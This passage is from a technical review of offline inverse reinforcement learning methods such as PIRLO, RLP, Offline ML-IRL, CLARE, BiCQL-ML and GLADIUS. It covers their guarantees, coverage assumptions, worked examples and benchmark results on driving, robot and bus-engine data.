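IRLO would wrongly certify a reward with x = 0.62, whereas PIRLO would leave it undecided. But PIRLO needs a lot of data. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 700 observations of this one action. PIRLO's general bound also has an extra term that grows with H⁶ and with 1/ρ′, where ρ′ is the probability of the rarest of the expert's own actions under the behaviour policy. Lazzati and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm would need less data.

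PIRLO also speeds up the computation by comparing the lowest possible value of the expert's action with the highest possible value of each alternative, even if no single environment produces both. This makes the cautious set smaller and the permissive set larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

### Checking a proposed reward

PIRLO sorts candidate rewards into those that fit, those that don't, and those it can't classify from the data. It can therefore check a reward written by hand or produced by another IRL method.

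Lazzati and colleagues tried this on recordings of ten people driving in a simulator of a three-lane highway. Each run lasted 400 steps, and the driver could turn left, turn right or continue. They reduced the 25 measurements at each step to 80 discrete states, pooled all ten drivers' runs as the second log, and treated one driver at a time as the expert. They then tested three rewards:

| Reward | Fits | Undecided | Doesn't fit |
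|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for whatever the driver did | 10 drivers | 0 | 0 |
| Penalises lane changes, a car in front, and an occupied right lane | 0 | 6 drivers | 4 drivers |
| The opposite of the previous reward | 0 | 0 | 10 drivers |

The check easily rejected the absurd reward. But the only reward it confirmed was the one that merely describes the behaviour, which can be found without an algorithm. It never confirmed the sensible reward, even with data from nine other drivers showing where alternative actions lead.

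The four rejections are hard to interpret because those drivers may have had other priorities, or the 80 states may have been too coarse. Merging states also made the drivers look inconsistent, which violates the assumption of a deterministic expert. Lazzati and colleagues had to delete some contradictory data because otherwise even the descriptive reward would have fallen outside the cautious set. The experiment illustrates the method but provides little evidence of how well it works.

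### A single pessimistic reward

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, had already given the first guarantees for offline IRL of this kind. They start from a formula that generates every reward in the older feasible set:

r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s,a) × [1 if a is not an expert action, otherwise 0]

V can be any function of the state and step within certain limits, and A can be any set of non-negative penalties. The first two terms of a compatible reward are potential shaping. The rest is a penalty for departing from the expert, and the expert's behaviour doesn't limit the size of that penalty.

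The RLP algorithm (Reward Learning with Pessimism) estimates the transitions and the expert's actions from the log, then subtracts a further penalty from the reward, which is larger where the log has less data. For actions missing from the log, this penalty is of order H, about as much as an agent could earn in a whole run. With high probability, the estimated reward is therefore never higher than the true reward for the same V and A, so an agent trained on it has no incentive to try unlogged actions.

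Zhao and colleagues can then guarantee that a good policy for the estimated reward is also good for the true one, provided the log covers some near-optimal policy well. The number of runs needed grows at most as H⁴S²C/ε², where C measures how well the log covers the policy of interest, averaged over states and actions. They also prove that when there are at least as many actions as states, no algorithm can improve much on this bound, except perhaps in its dependence on H. The bound doesn't contain ρ, so rare blunders elsewhere in the log don't affect it.

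Lazzati and colleagues object that RLP targets the older feasible set, which nobody can recover from partial data. They say its rewards therefore make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the behaviour policy covers the expert's well. They point out that a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others always makes the expert exactly optimal, though that reward again only describes the behaviour. RLP seems better for training a new agent when the analyst has some V and A in mind, while PIRLO is more useful for finding out which goals the evidence rules out.

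Instead of expert runs, RLP can also use the behaviour policy's runs, with a yes-or-no label on each action for whether the expert might have taken it. TAMER's approval and disapproval could serve as these labels, so RLP could in principle use the ratings that INFORM does not use. But the labels would have to be consistent, and a person who praises a clumsy action because it is an improvement, or says nothing about a good one, supplies a wrong or missing label.

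### Larger problems and imperfect experts

All of these methods need a list of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that the feasible set becomes impractical to learn when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transitions have a simple linear structure. They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score, the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under the candidate reward. A score of 0 means the reward is in the feasible set. In the example with an unlogged action, the yes-or-no test leaves a reward with x = 0.3 undecided, while the new method shows that its score is between 0 and 0.3.

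The score solves the problem for large state spaces only when the learner can explore. The offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, still needs a finite list of states, and the amount of data it requires depends on the rarest logged combination. Its guarantees therefore do not cover a task like Pusher, which has continuous positions. The score also makes it easy to allow for an imperfect expert, since the analyst can accept rewards under which the expert's shortfall lies within a stated range, without needing more data.

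*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. The analyst declares the largest shortfall each demonstrator could have. A reward stays in the joint set only if every demonstrator's shortfall under that reward is within its limit, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if it tries new actions and its limit is small enough. A sufficient condition is ε′ < α/n, where ε′ is the new limit, α is the share of time the demonstrator spends on state-action pairs missing from the earlier data, and n is the number of pairs already present. This condition is strict. With n = 50 and α = 0.2, meeting it requires a limit below 0.004, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. The set may still shrink when the condition fails.

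Kim and colleagues also show that the right set of rewards can be recovered even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal. For every seriously wrong reward, the data must include a demonstrator whose shortfall under that reward would exceed the declared limit. Some of the limits must also be nearly exact, because a limit that is too generous excludes no rewards and one that is too small can exclude the true reward.

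### The same expert in several environments

Even unlimited data from one environment leaves many rewards possible. Observing the expert in a second environment or under a second discount factor can rule out some of them.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to choose for expert demonstrations. They assume a soft-optimal expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner has to find the weights. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list, such as mazes with different walls, and asks the expert for demonstrations there.

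For each environment, they calculate how much the expert's policy would change if the weights changed slightly in each direction. If it wouldn't change at all, demonstrations in that environment contain no information about that direction. This happens, for instance, with potential shaping and with rewards in places the expert can't reach. The learner first goes through all the environments to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the environment that is most informative about the directions it has learned least about.

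After this warm-up, the error across the listed environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the list, directions that no listed environment reveals may add further error, which more demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten environments to choose from. After 100 demonstrations, they trained policies on the learned reward in 1,000 new environments and measured the largest shortfall. In one test, the ten environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other, some were alike and others unusual:

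| Method | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment, inferred reward | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| One environment, behaviour cloning | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Variety mattered more than clever selection when the differences were similar, though selection helped most when they were mixed. In the last two rows, the cloned policy did better in new environments than the reward inferred from the same kind of data. The usual argument for IRL over cloning, that a reward transfers better than a policy, may therefore not hold for a log from a single environment.

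In a set of 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up matched with 20 demonstrations what taking turns achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. There, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the places it can still reach. The version with a warm-up, the one with a proof, caught up only after about 60 demonstrations, so the theory is more conservative than necessary.

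This method needs new demonstrations from the expert as it runs, so it is not offline. But the learner can also choose all the environments before seeing any data. Someone planning to teach a robot and analyse the log later could therefore vary the furniture between lessons. For INFORM, teaching the agent in two or three different mazes would probably reveal more about the goal than extra episodes in the original maze.

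### Coverage in a taught agent's log

A log left by a taught agent contains no expert, so the analyst has to choose a policy to treat as one. The obvious choice is the agent's late policy, with the late runs as the expert's log and the whole history as the second log. The expert-covering assumption then holds automatically, because the history includes the late runs. A TAMER agent is also greedy, which is a problem for IQ-Learn but suits a method that assumes a deterministic expert.

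If the analyst wants the policy the teacher would have liked best, the assumption that the logged behavior is optimal may fail, because a TAMER agent may never have tried the best action. The feasible set then contains goals that explain the behavior the agent learned, and the teacher's actual goal may not be among them. Allowing for suboptimal behavior can bring that goal back into the set, but the analyst can't tell from the log of states and actions how far the behavior fell short.

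Early exploration makes such a log more useful than an expert's. The log records what happened after each action the teacher rejected, and these records allow the cautious set to include goals with delayed benefits. Later training adds hardly any such records. Suppose the robot takes a wrong turn in 5 of its first 20 runs, its owner disapproves, and it never takes that turn again. The turn appears in 25% of the runs at that point, in 5% after 100 runs and in 0.5% after 1,000. IRLO's bound gets worse as this share falls, even though the log still contains five observations of the turn. The extra runs improve only the estimates along the approved route.

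Whether five observations are enough depends on the environment. In a maze where every move has a fixed result, one is enough if the analyst knows this. If results vary, PIRLO gains almost nothing from five observations. In the tiny problem above, even ten would leave a margin of 0.7 on a probability, which is little better than having no observations of the action.

Separating the data by step makes the shortage worse. INFORM's maze has 120 combinations of cell and action, or 3,600 if each of 30 steps is counted separately. But 100 episodes of at most 30 steps contain at most 3,000 transitions. The walls don't move during a run, so it makes sense to pool the steps when estimating where actions lead. The published guarantees also assume that the runs are independent and come from one fixed policy, whereas a learner's policy depends on its earlier runs.

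The early runs might also provide evidence about the goal. With Kim and colleagues' method, an analyst could treat each stage of training as a separate demonstrator, with a looser limit on the shortfall for early stages than for later ones. Someone would have to set those limits, perhaps using the teacher's ratings or the success rate at each stage. A teacher could also improve the log by making the agent try alternatives after it has found an acceptable route.

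## Offline ML-IRL: adding a learned model of the environment

The feasible-set methods need a finite list of states and do not determine where unlogged actions lead. An analyst can instead fit a model that predicts the next state, which also works for robots with continuous positions, and distrust its predictions where the log has little data. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with Offline ML-IRL (ML stands for maximum likelihood), which searches for the reward function that makes a few expert trajectories as likely as possible.

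### Two logs and two nested problems

Offline ML-IRL uses two logs, neither of which contains rewards. The first is a large collection of transitions (state, action, next state) from behaviour of any quality. The second is a handful of complete expert trajectories. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a world model, P̂(s′|s,a), to the large log. In the experiments, this is a set of neural networks trained separately, each of which predicts an average next state and a spread around it.
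2. Define a penalty, U(s,a), which is more negative where the model is less certain. One version is minus the largest spread that any of the networks predicts.
3. Improve the policy inside the model, using the current reward plus U.
4. Run this policy in the model to generate a trajectory, compare it with an expert trajectory, and adjust the reward in the expert's favour.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

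The steps approximately solve one problem nested inside another. The outer problem is to choose the reward's parameters, θ, to maximise

L(θ) = Eₑ[Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

where Eₑ is an average over expert trajectories. The inner problem defines π_θ as the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) + U(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)))]

in the learned model, where H is the usual bonus for random choices. π_θ is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the reward r_θ + U.

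The outer objective is the same log-likelihood that behaviour cloning maximises, except that the policy must be soft-optimal for some reward. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, this doesn't restrict the policy, because r = log π − U makes any policy π soft-optimal. The method can differ from cloning only because its reward is less flexible. A neural network, for example, tends to give similar rewards to similar situations. If the agent drifts off the expert's route, a cloned policy has no data to copy, but a policy that plans in the learned model can return to states with high rewards.

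### Expert visits minus model visits

To find out how to change the reward, Zeng and colleagues substitute log π = Q − V into L and apply the soft Bellman equation. If the model is accurate along the expert's route, the values of successive states cancel, as they do in IQ-Learn, leaving

L̂(θ) = Eₑ[Σ γᵗ (r_θ(sₜ,aₜ) + U(sₜ,aₜ))] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

The gradient of this simpler objective is

∇L̂(θ) = Eₑ[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − Eₘ[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)]

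where Eₘ is an average over runs of π_θ in the learned model. If every state and action has its own reward, each update changes r(s,a) in proportion to the expert's discounted visits minus the model's. The reward rises where the expert goes more often than the simulated agent and falls where the simulated agent goes more often than the expert. The updates stop when the two sets of visits match.

### A door the robot never opened

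Subtracting model visits can turn a mistake in the model into a false reward. Suppose the cleaning robot can leave the floor through a corridor to its dock or a door to a balcony. The expert always takes the corridor, and nobody opens the door in either log. The balcony is worthless, but the owner doesn't mind if the robot opens the door, so the true reward for opening it is 0.

The world model has to guess what is behind the door. Suppose it wrongly predicts the dock. With γ = 0.9 and the dock's value held at 10, the corridor is worth 9, and so is the door. The simulated robot therefore opens the door half the time. Since the expert never does, each update lowers the reward for opening it:

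| Penalty on the door | Q(door) with a reward of 0 | Chance of opening it | Reward that reduces the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 50% | −4.6 |
| 2 | 7 | 12% | −2.6 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.1% | None needed |

Without the penalty, the method learns a strongly negative reward for the door, as if the owner disliked it. This is harmless while the door leads nowhere useful, but if someone later builds a ramp from the balcony to the dock, a robot trained on this reward could avoid the shorter route for no reason. With a penalty of 7, the model's uncertainty explains why the expert stayed away, so the door's reward stays close to 0.

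The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh any benefit the model wrongly predicts, and it has to apply where data is missing. The predicted spread is only an indirect sign of missing data, since the networks can make similar, confident but wrong predictions in a region without training data, and they can predict a wide spread in a well-covered region where outcomes are random.

### The coverage theorem

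Zeng and colleagues prove that the large log doesn't need to cover every state and action, only those the expert visits. Let Ω be the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits with a probability above zero, and Sᴱ the set of states it visits. In a finite environment where the analyst estimates the model by counting, the fitted reward's likelihood L falls short of the highest possible value by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every pair in Ω appears often enough and the number of transitions is at least of order

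γ²C² |Ω| |Sᴱ| ln(|Ω|/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

Here C is a bound on the size of the value function, which can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Halving the error takes four times as much data. Looking further ahead also increases the error bound. For the same average error per step, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 120.

This result applies to any bounded reward function, but it assumes that the analyst has found the best parameters. For smooth nonlinear rewards, including suitable neural networks, Zeng and colleagues prove only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. Their bound on the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of iterations, down to a floor set by the error in the estimates of Q. Such a point may not be a global optimum, but they prove that it always is when the reward is a weighted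 sum of known features, so in that case the likelihood guarantee applies to what the algorithm finds.

The theorem is a guarantee about imitation, although Kang summarises it as a bound on the error in the reward. The likelihood L compares the expert with policies that are optimal in the learned model, so a reward can have a high likelihood because it compensates for the model's mistakes. In the door example, the expert never opens the door, so (floor, door) is not in Ω and the guarantee holds with no penalty. The fitted policy takes the corridor, as the expert does, but the reward is still wrong. A high likelihood also does not rule out potential shaping.

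The reduction in required coverage also depends on the kind of expert. Zeng and colleagues show that the fitted policy is close to the expert's if the expert is soft-optimal in the learned model with the penalty included. But a soft-optimal expert takes every action with nonzero probability, so Ω contains every state-action pair reachable from the start, and the theorem's condition amounts to full coverage. In practice, the requirement is milder, because the error in L̂ weights each model error by how often the expert visits that pair. The theorem also assumes that the average over expert trajectories is known exactly, so it doesn't bound how many trajectories are needed.

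### Results on D4RL

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots from D4RL. The large log was one of three kinds: medium, medium-replay, or medium-expert, which adds a million transitions from an expert-level policy to the medium log. They removed the rewards and supplied 1, 5 or 10 separate expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each. These are the average scores over six random seeds with five expert trajectories:

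| Robot | Cloning | ValueDICE | ML-IRL, medium | ML-IRL, medium-replay | ML-IRL, medium-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,472 | 1,125 | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 2,329 | 3,191 | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL outscored the other methods on Half-Cheetah and Walker with every log. With the medium-expert log, it came within 8% of the expert's score on Half-Cheetah and 5% on Hopper, but reached only 78% of it on Walker. It did poorly on Hopper with the other logs. With ten expert trajectories and the medium log, it scored 2,461 on Hopper, while ValueDICE scored 3,443 and even cloning scored 3,237.

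The number of expert trajectories made little difference to Offline ML-IRL. On Half-Cheetah with the medium-expert log, it scored 10,812 with one trajectory and 11,276 with ten, while the score for behavior cloning rose from 2,799 to 4,936.

The most relevant comparison for a learner's log is between the medium and medium-replay logs. Although the medium-replay log includes the agent's poor early attempts, it gave a much higher score than the medium log on Half-Cheetah and Hopper and about the same score on Walker. The same was true with one expert trajectory. A log that includes early failures can therefore be good training data for a world model, as long as a separate set of trajectories defines the goal.

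The comparison with cloning and ValueDICE is uneven, because those methods used only the expert trajectories and not the large log. Zeng and colleagues left out IQ-Learn, whose performance was unstable. They also took the settings for policy training, including the size of the penalty, from earlier work that had tuned them for offline reinforcement learning with known rewards. Someone with a new robot and no rewards would have to choose these settings another way.

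To test the reward itself, Zeng and colleagues recovered one with the medium-expert log, used it to label every transition in the medium-replay log, and trained a new policy on the labelled data with an ordinary offline method. The new policy performed about as well as one from running Offline ML-IRL directly on the medium-replay log, so the reward contains enough information to train another policy. But the robot, its physics and its task were the same in both logs, so the test couldn't reveal an error like the one in the door's reward. Offline training on D4RL may also succeed with a poor reward (see the section on human comparisons of stored trajectories).

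### CLARE: putting the caution into the reward

An earlier method also combines a learned model with a small expert log and a larger mixed one, but uses the model's uncertainty differently. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, give each logged state and action a weight, β(s,a), and choose the reward that minimises

Eₘ[r(s,a)] − Eₑ[r(s,a)] − E_D[β(s,a)r(s,a)] + Eₘ[r(s,a)²]

Eₘ is the average over the policy's runs in the model, Eₑ the average over the expert's data, and E_D the average over both logs combined. The code also averages the squared reward over the logged data. The first two terms raise the reward for what the expert does and lower it for what the simulated agent does, as in Offline ML-IRL. The weights change which behaviour the agent should match.

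CLARE removes an expert action from the target by giving it a negative weight when the model's uncertainty about it exceeds a chosen threshold. It then spreads the removed share evenly over all logged actions about which the model is confident, including those that aren't the expert's. Suppose the logs contain 100 expert actions and 900 others, and the model is uncertain about 20 of the expert's actions. If it is confident about 800 actions in total, 80 of them the expert's, then 20% of the target moves to those 800 actions. Since 90% of them are not the expert's, 18% of the target is now behaviour of unknown quality.

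Yue and colleagues derive this scheme from a bound on how far the learned policy's true return can fall below the expert's. With rewards between −1 and 1 and returns measured as an average per step, the gap is at most

(2γ/(1 − γ)) × (model error where the policy goes) + 2 × (distance from the logged expert data) + 2 × (distance between the logged expert data and the expert's true behaviour)

where each error or distance is a total variation distance between 0 and 1. The bound explains why the policy should avoid places where the model is poor, but it is too loose to certify a policy. At γ = 0.99, the first multiplier is 198, so an average model error of 1% already contributes 1.98, when the largest possible gap is 2.

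The experiments show how much difference caution makes. Yue and colleagues built a naive competitor, MOMAX, by putting an existing method for cautious offline learning inside ordinary IRL, without caution in the reward. It never scored above 114 on any of 12 combinations of robot and data. CLARE scored between 1,114 and 4,991 on the same combinations. In a separate test, they varied the data that accompanied 5,000 expert steps:

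| Robot | Expert steps only | Plus 5,000 random steps | Plus 5,000 medium steps | Plus 5,000 more expert steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1,714 | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 |
| Ant | 1,978 | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 |
| Walker | 2,858 | 2,974 | 3,613 | 4,991 |
| Hopper | 1,886 | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 |

Medium data helped on every robot and was almost as useful as more expert data on two of them. Random data made hardly any difference, except on Half-Cheetah, where it was harmful. A robot that acts at random soon falls over or stays near where it started, so its log contains few of the states an expert reaches. The mixed log can be low quality, but it still has to overlap with the states the expert reaches.

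In Zeng and colleagues' tests, CLARE did far worse on some tasks, scoring 841 on Half-Cheetah with the medium log and five expert trajectories. They explain that CLARE matches the combined data, so when expert steps are a tiny fraction of the total, it mostly imitates the mediocre steps. This explanation only partly fits how CLARE weights the data. If the model's uncertainty is low for all the expert's steps, every weight is 0 and CLARE is trained to match the expert alone. However, its policy training also includes a term that rewards copying logged actions. Its results also depend on the uncertainty threshold, which Yue and colleagues chose for each task by comparing scores, so a poor choice could account for some of the gap.

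CLARE's reward is harder to interpret because it combines the expert's goal with caution about the model. When Yue and colleagues used it to train a new agent in the real simulator, training was more stable than with the true reward, which they attribute to the risk penalties built into CLARE's reward. But someone using it to learn the expert's goal would have to separate the expert's preferences from the effects of gaps in the analyst's log. Offline ML-IRL keeps U as a separate term and reports only r.

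### BiCQL-ML: caution without a world model

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, removes both the world model and the explicit policy. The method alternates between a Q-function and a reward. It fits the Q-function to the current reward with conservative Q-learning, which adds

α(log Σ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a))

to the usual Bellman error, where a is the logged action and the sum runs over all actions b. This lowers the values of actions missing from the log. The next step would be to change the reward so that the expert's actions become more likely, but once Q is fixed, the likelihood no longer depends on the reward and its gradient is zero. The method therefore fits the reward to Q(s,a) − γV(s′), which is IQ-Learn's formula.

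Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the caution term equals −α log π(a|s), so minimising it is behaviour cloning on the logged data. If the Q-function has a separate entry for each state and action and the data come only from the expert, the two steps converge only when the Q-function reproduces the expert's action frequencies. Many rewards, related by potential shaping, then fit equally well. Park's proof that the method converges to a unique reward rules this out by assuming that each round of updates brings any two candidate rewards closer together. If the data also contain poor behaviour, the caution term favours copying that too.

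Park tested BiCQL-ML on four simulated robots with 1 and 10 expert trajectories. With one trajectory, it outperformed cloning, ValueDICE and the adversarial method DAC on three robots, but ValueDICE did slightly better on Half-Cheetah. To obtain these scores, Park learned the reward from a fixed log, then used it to train a new policy in the live simulator, an advantage cloning did not have. Park didn't compare BiCQL-ML with Offline ML-IRL, CLARE or IQ-Learn, so there is no evidence that dropping the world model improves on them.

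*OffSim* (Ahn, Baek and colleagues, 2025) continues the work on world models with a model-based form of offline IRL meant to save people from building a simulator and writing a reward function by hand.

### Errors that caution leaves in place

Kang regards Offline ML-IRL as a neural version of a method that economists have long used to estimate preferences from choices. Both methods start by estimating the transition probabilities. The amount of data needed to do this accurately grows rapidly with the number of variables that describe a state, and errors in the transition model carry over into the reward. Kang also objects that the policy problem is still nested inside the reward problem. Offline ML-IRL reduces the computation by improving the policy for only 20 simulated episodes between reward updates, instead of fully solving the policy problem each time. The computation is manageable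 on tasks of this size. CLARE, which alternates in a similar way, finished within an hour on one workstation. But the alternation adds settings to tune, and its convergence guarantee holds only if the policy keeps up with the changing reward.

Kang considers the penalty useful but separate from the method of inference, since an analyst could add it to almost any other estimator, including those that need no transition model. The penalty stops a policy from exploiting places where the model's estimated uncertainty is high, but it can't correct errors where that estimate is low, and it supplies no information about what the expert would have preferred in either case.

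Using the penalty also means assuming that the expert avoids uncertainty. In the door example, the real expert avoids the door because it knows the balcony is worthless, but in the fitted model, the same choice is due to uncertainty. Both explanations give the same reward here, but the rewards can differ if the expert had mistaken beliefs about the environment. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates the expert's reward and the expert's own model of the environment together, starting from an assumption about how accurate the expert's beliefs are.

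### Using a taught agent's history

Offline ML-IRL could split a taught agent's log as the feasible-set methods do, using the late runs to define the goal and the whole history to train the world model. A few demonstrations by the teacher could replace the late runs. The model would learn from the failures where bad actions lead, whereas INFORM's printed objective gives the failures no clear purpose. This arrangement would also suit Pusher, which the feasible-set methods do not.

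The late runs of a TAMER agent would still be an imperfect substitute for expert runs. As with IQ-Learn, the agent's greedy choices don't determine the size of the recovered reward. Here, that size would depend on the network and on when training stops.

When the log comes from teaching, the penalty can make the method miss what the teacher disapproved of. Those actions are among the rarest in a TAMER agent's log, so the model may be uncertain about them. Suppose the owner had scolded the robot the one time it opened the balcony door. With a large penalty on the door, the method would again find a reward near 0, even though the owner didn't want the door opened. The scolding is in the stored ratings, but Offline ML-IRL doesn't use them. Zeng and colleagues name the reliance on demonstrations alone as a limitation and suggest adding people's preferences as a second source of evidence about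 the reward.

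## GLADIUS: a known reference action to fix the reward

Economists were inferring rewards from logged behaviour before Ng and Russell posed the IRL problem in 2000. In 1987, John Rust studied how the manager of a bus company decided when to replace engines. An engine costs more to maintain as its mileage rises, while replacing it is expensive but resets the mileage. The log records each bus's mileage and the manager's choice in each period, and the aim is to recover the costs that explain those choices.

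Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model. It is the version of the soft-optimal model in which choices vary because of private random shocks, not a bonus for randomness. Kang's proof that the two versions agree assumes that the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. For example, if two options both have Q = 0 and the Gumbel shocks average zero, the better option is worth log 2, or about 0.69, on average. This equals the bonus for tossing a coin between them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the economists' explanation more natural for people, since it is unclear why anyone would value randomness for its own sake.

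The two fields differ more in how they deal with potential shaping. Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, called the reference or anchor action. Kang gives engine replacement as the standard example, because an analyst can look up the price of a new engine. Rust's own method, however, estimates the replacement cost. The PyPI package *econirl* obtains about 3.07 from Rust's data, in units set by the size of the shocks. An analyst can estimate this cost by assuming a simple formula for maintenance, such as a fixed cost per mile, which leaves only two unknown numbers. If the reference reward is known, the analyst doesn't need the formula.

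### From choices to rewards in three steps

Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that knowing the reward of a reference action in each state is enough to determine the whole reward function, given the policy, the transition probabilities and γ. Let a₀ be the reference action in state s, and g(s) its reward.

1. Choice probabilities give differences in Q. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), subtracting the equation for a₀ from the equation for a gives

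Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)

2. The reference action fixes the level of Q. The same formula gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s), while the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + γE[V(s′)]. Setting these equal,

V(s) = g(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ follows a₀

Only V is unknown here. The equation has exactly one bounded solution, because substituting a wrong guess for V into the right side shrinks the guess's largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

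3. The Bellman equation then gives every other reward, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

For the cleaning robot, suppose the analyst knows that moving earns 0 in both states. The log shows that the robot moves 66.5% of the time on the floor and 15.6% of the time at the dock. Step 2 becomes

V(floor) = 0.408 + 0.9V(dock)

V(dock) = 1.856 + 0.9V(floor)

The solution is V(floor) = 10.94 and V(dock) = 11.70. Moving out of the dock therefore has a Q-value of 11.70 − 1.86 = 9.84. The Q-value of staying at the dock is higher by log(0.844/0.156) = 1.69, which makes it 11.53. Step 3 then gives the true rewards, 1 for staying at the dock and 0 for staying on the floor.

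### Why one next state is not enough

If there are only a few states, the analyst can estimate the transition probabilities by counting and solve these equations directly. Counting is infeasible with many variables, so a neural network has to learn Q from single transitions. When transitions are random, the network learns the wrong Q from the obvious method, which is to replace E[V(s′)] with V at the one next state in the log and minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

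Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its correct Q-value is 4.5. The logged transitions give errors of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and 0 − 4.5 = −4.5. These average to zero, as they should, but their squares average 20.25. In general,

average squared one-sample error = (true Bellman error)² + γ² × variance of V(s′)

The variance would be harmless if it were constant, but it depends on the function being fitted. If the network valued the two states at 9 and 1 instead, the action's Q-value would still be 4.5 and its true error still 0, but the average square would fall to 12.96. Training therefore pulls the values of different outcomes together, and more data doesn't help.

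This is the double-sampling bias. Two independent next states from the same state and action would remove it, because the analyst could multiply their two errors instead of squaring one. But in a log with continuous measurements, the same state hardly ever occurs twice. If every action has a fixed result, the variance is zero and there is no bias.

### Two losses and an auxiliary regression

GLADIUS, introduced by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, turns the three-step proof into a training procedure that needs no transition model. It fits a Q-function by minimising the average of two losses over the log. The first is −log π(a|s), the behaviour-cloning loss, which fixes the differences in Q. The second applies only to steps on which the agent took the reference action:

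(g(s) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a₀))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a₀))²

The first square is the one-sample Bellman error. The second removes the variance. ζ (zeta) is another network, trained to predict V(s′) from the state and action. The best prediction is the mean of V(s′), and its average squared error is the variance. In the example above, ζ = 5 has an average squared error of 25, so the corrected error is 20.25 − 0.81 × 25 = 0.

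Training alternates between two updates:

1. With Q fixed, adjust ζ to predict V(s′) better on a batch of logged transitions, whatever the action.
2. With ζ fixed, adjust Q to reduce the sum of the two losses.

GLADIUS finally computes the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). Rawat and Rust trace the correction to Antos and colleagues in 2008, who warned that it could add a lot of computation. Kang and colleagues combine it with the likelihood and prove that the training can find the best solution.

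The proof requires that the Q-network can represent the true Q-function, and that small changes to either network's weights can adjust its outputs at all the logged points independently. The squared gradient is then at least a constant multiple of the remaining loss, so training can't get stuck at a poor solution. If the step sizes also shrink suitably and a further condition links the loss to errors in Q, one part of the error in Q falls as one over the square root of the number of logged transitions, and the rest shrinks with more training.

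The flexibility condition is demanding because a network can't adjust more outputs independently than it has weights. Very wide networks can satisfy it, but Kang and colleagues used two hidden layers of ten units in their bus experiments. This may be enough for 20 mileages and two actions. Their largest test has about 80,000 training transitions, almost all with different states, so the network has far fewer weights than the condition requires. The results of that test are evidence that the method works in practice, but the proof doesn't explain them.

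### The bus-engine experiments

Kang and colleagues simulated a manager whose maintenance cost equals the mileage, on a scale from 1 to 20, and whose replacement cost is 5. Without a replacement, the mileage rises by 1 to 4 units at random. They set γ to 0.95 and recorded 100 periods per bus. The table shows the average percentage error in the recovered rewards, weighted by how often each state and action occurs:

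| Buses | Rust's method | Offline ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | none | 119 | 46 |

Rust's method and Offline ML-IRL had the exact transition probabilities and the correct cost formula. SAmQ, which groups similar states, ran out of memory on the larger logs.

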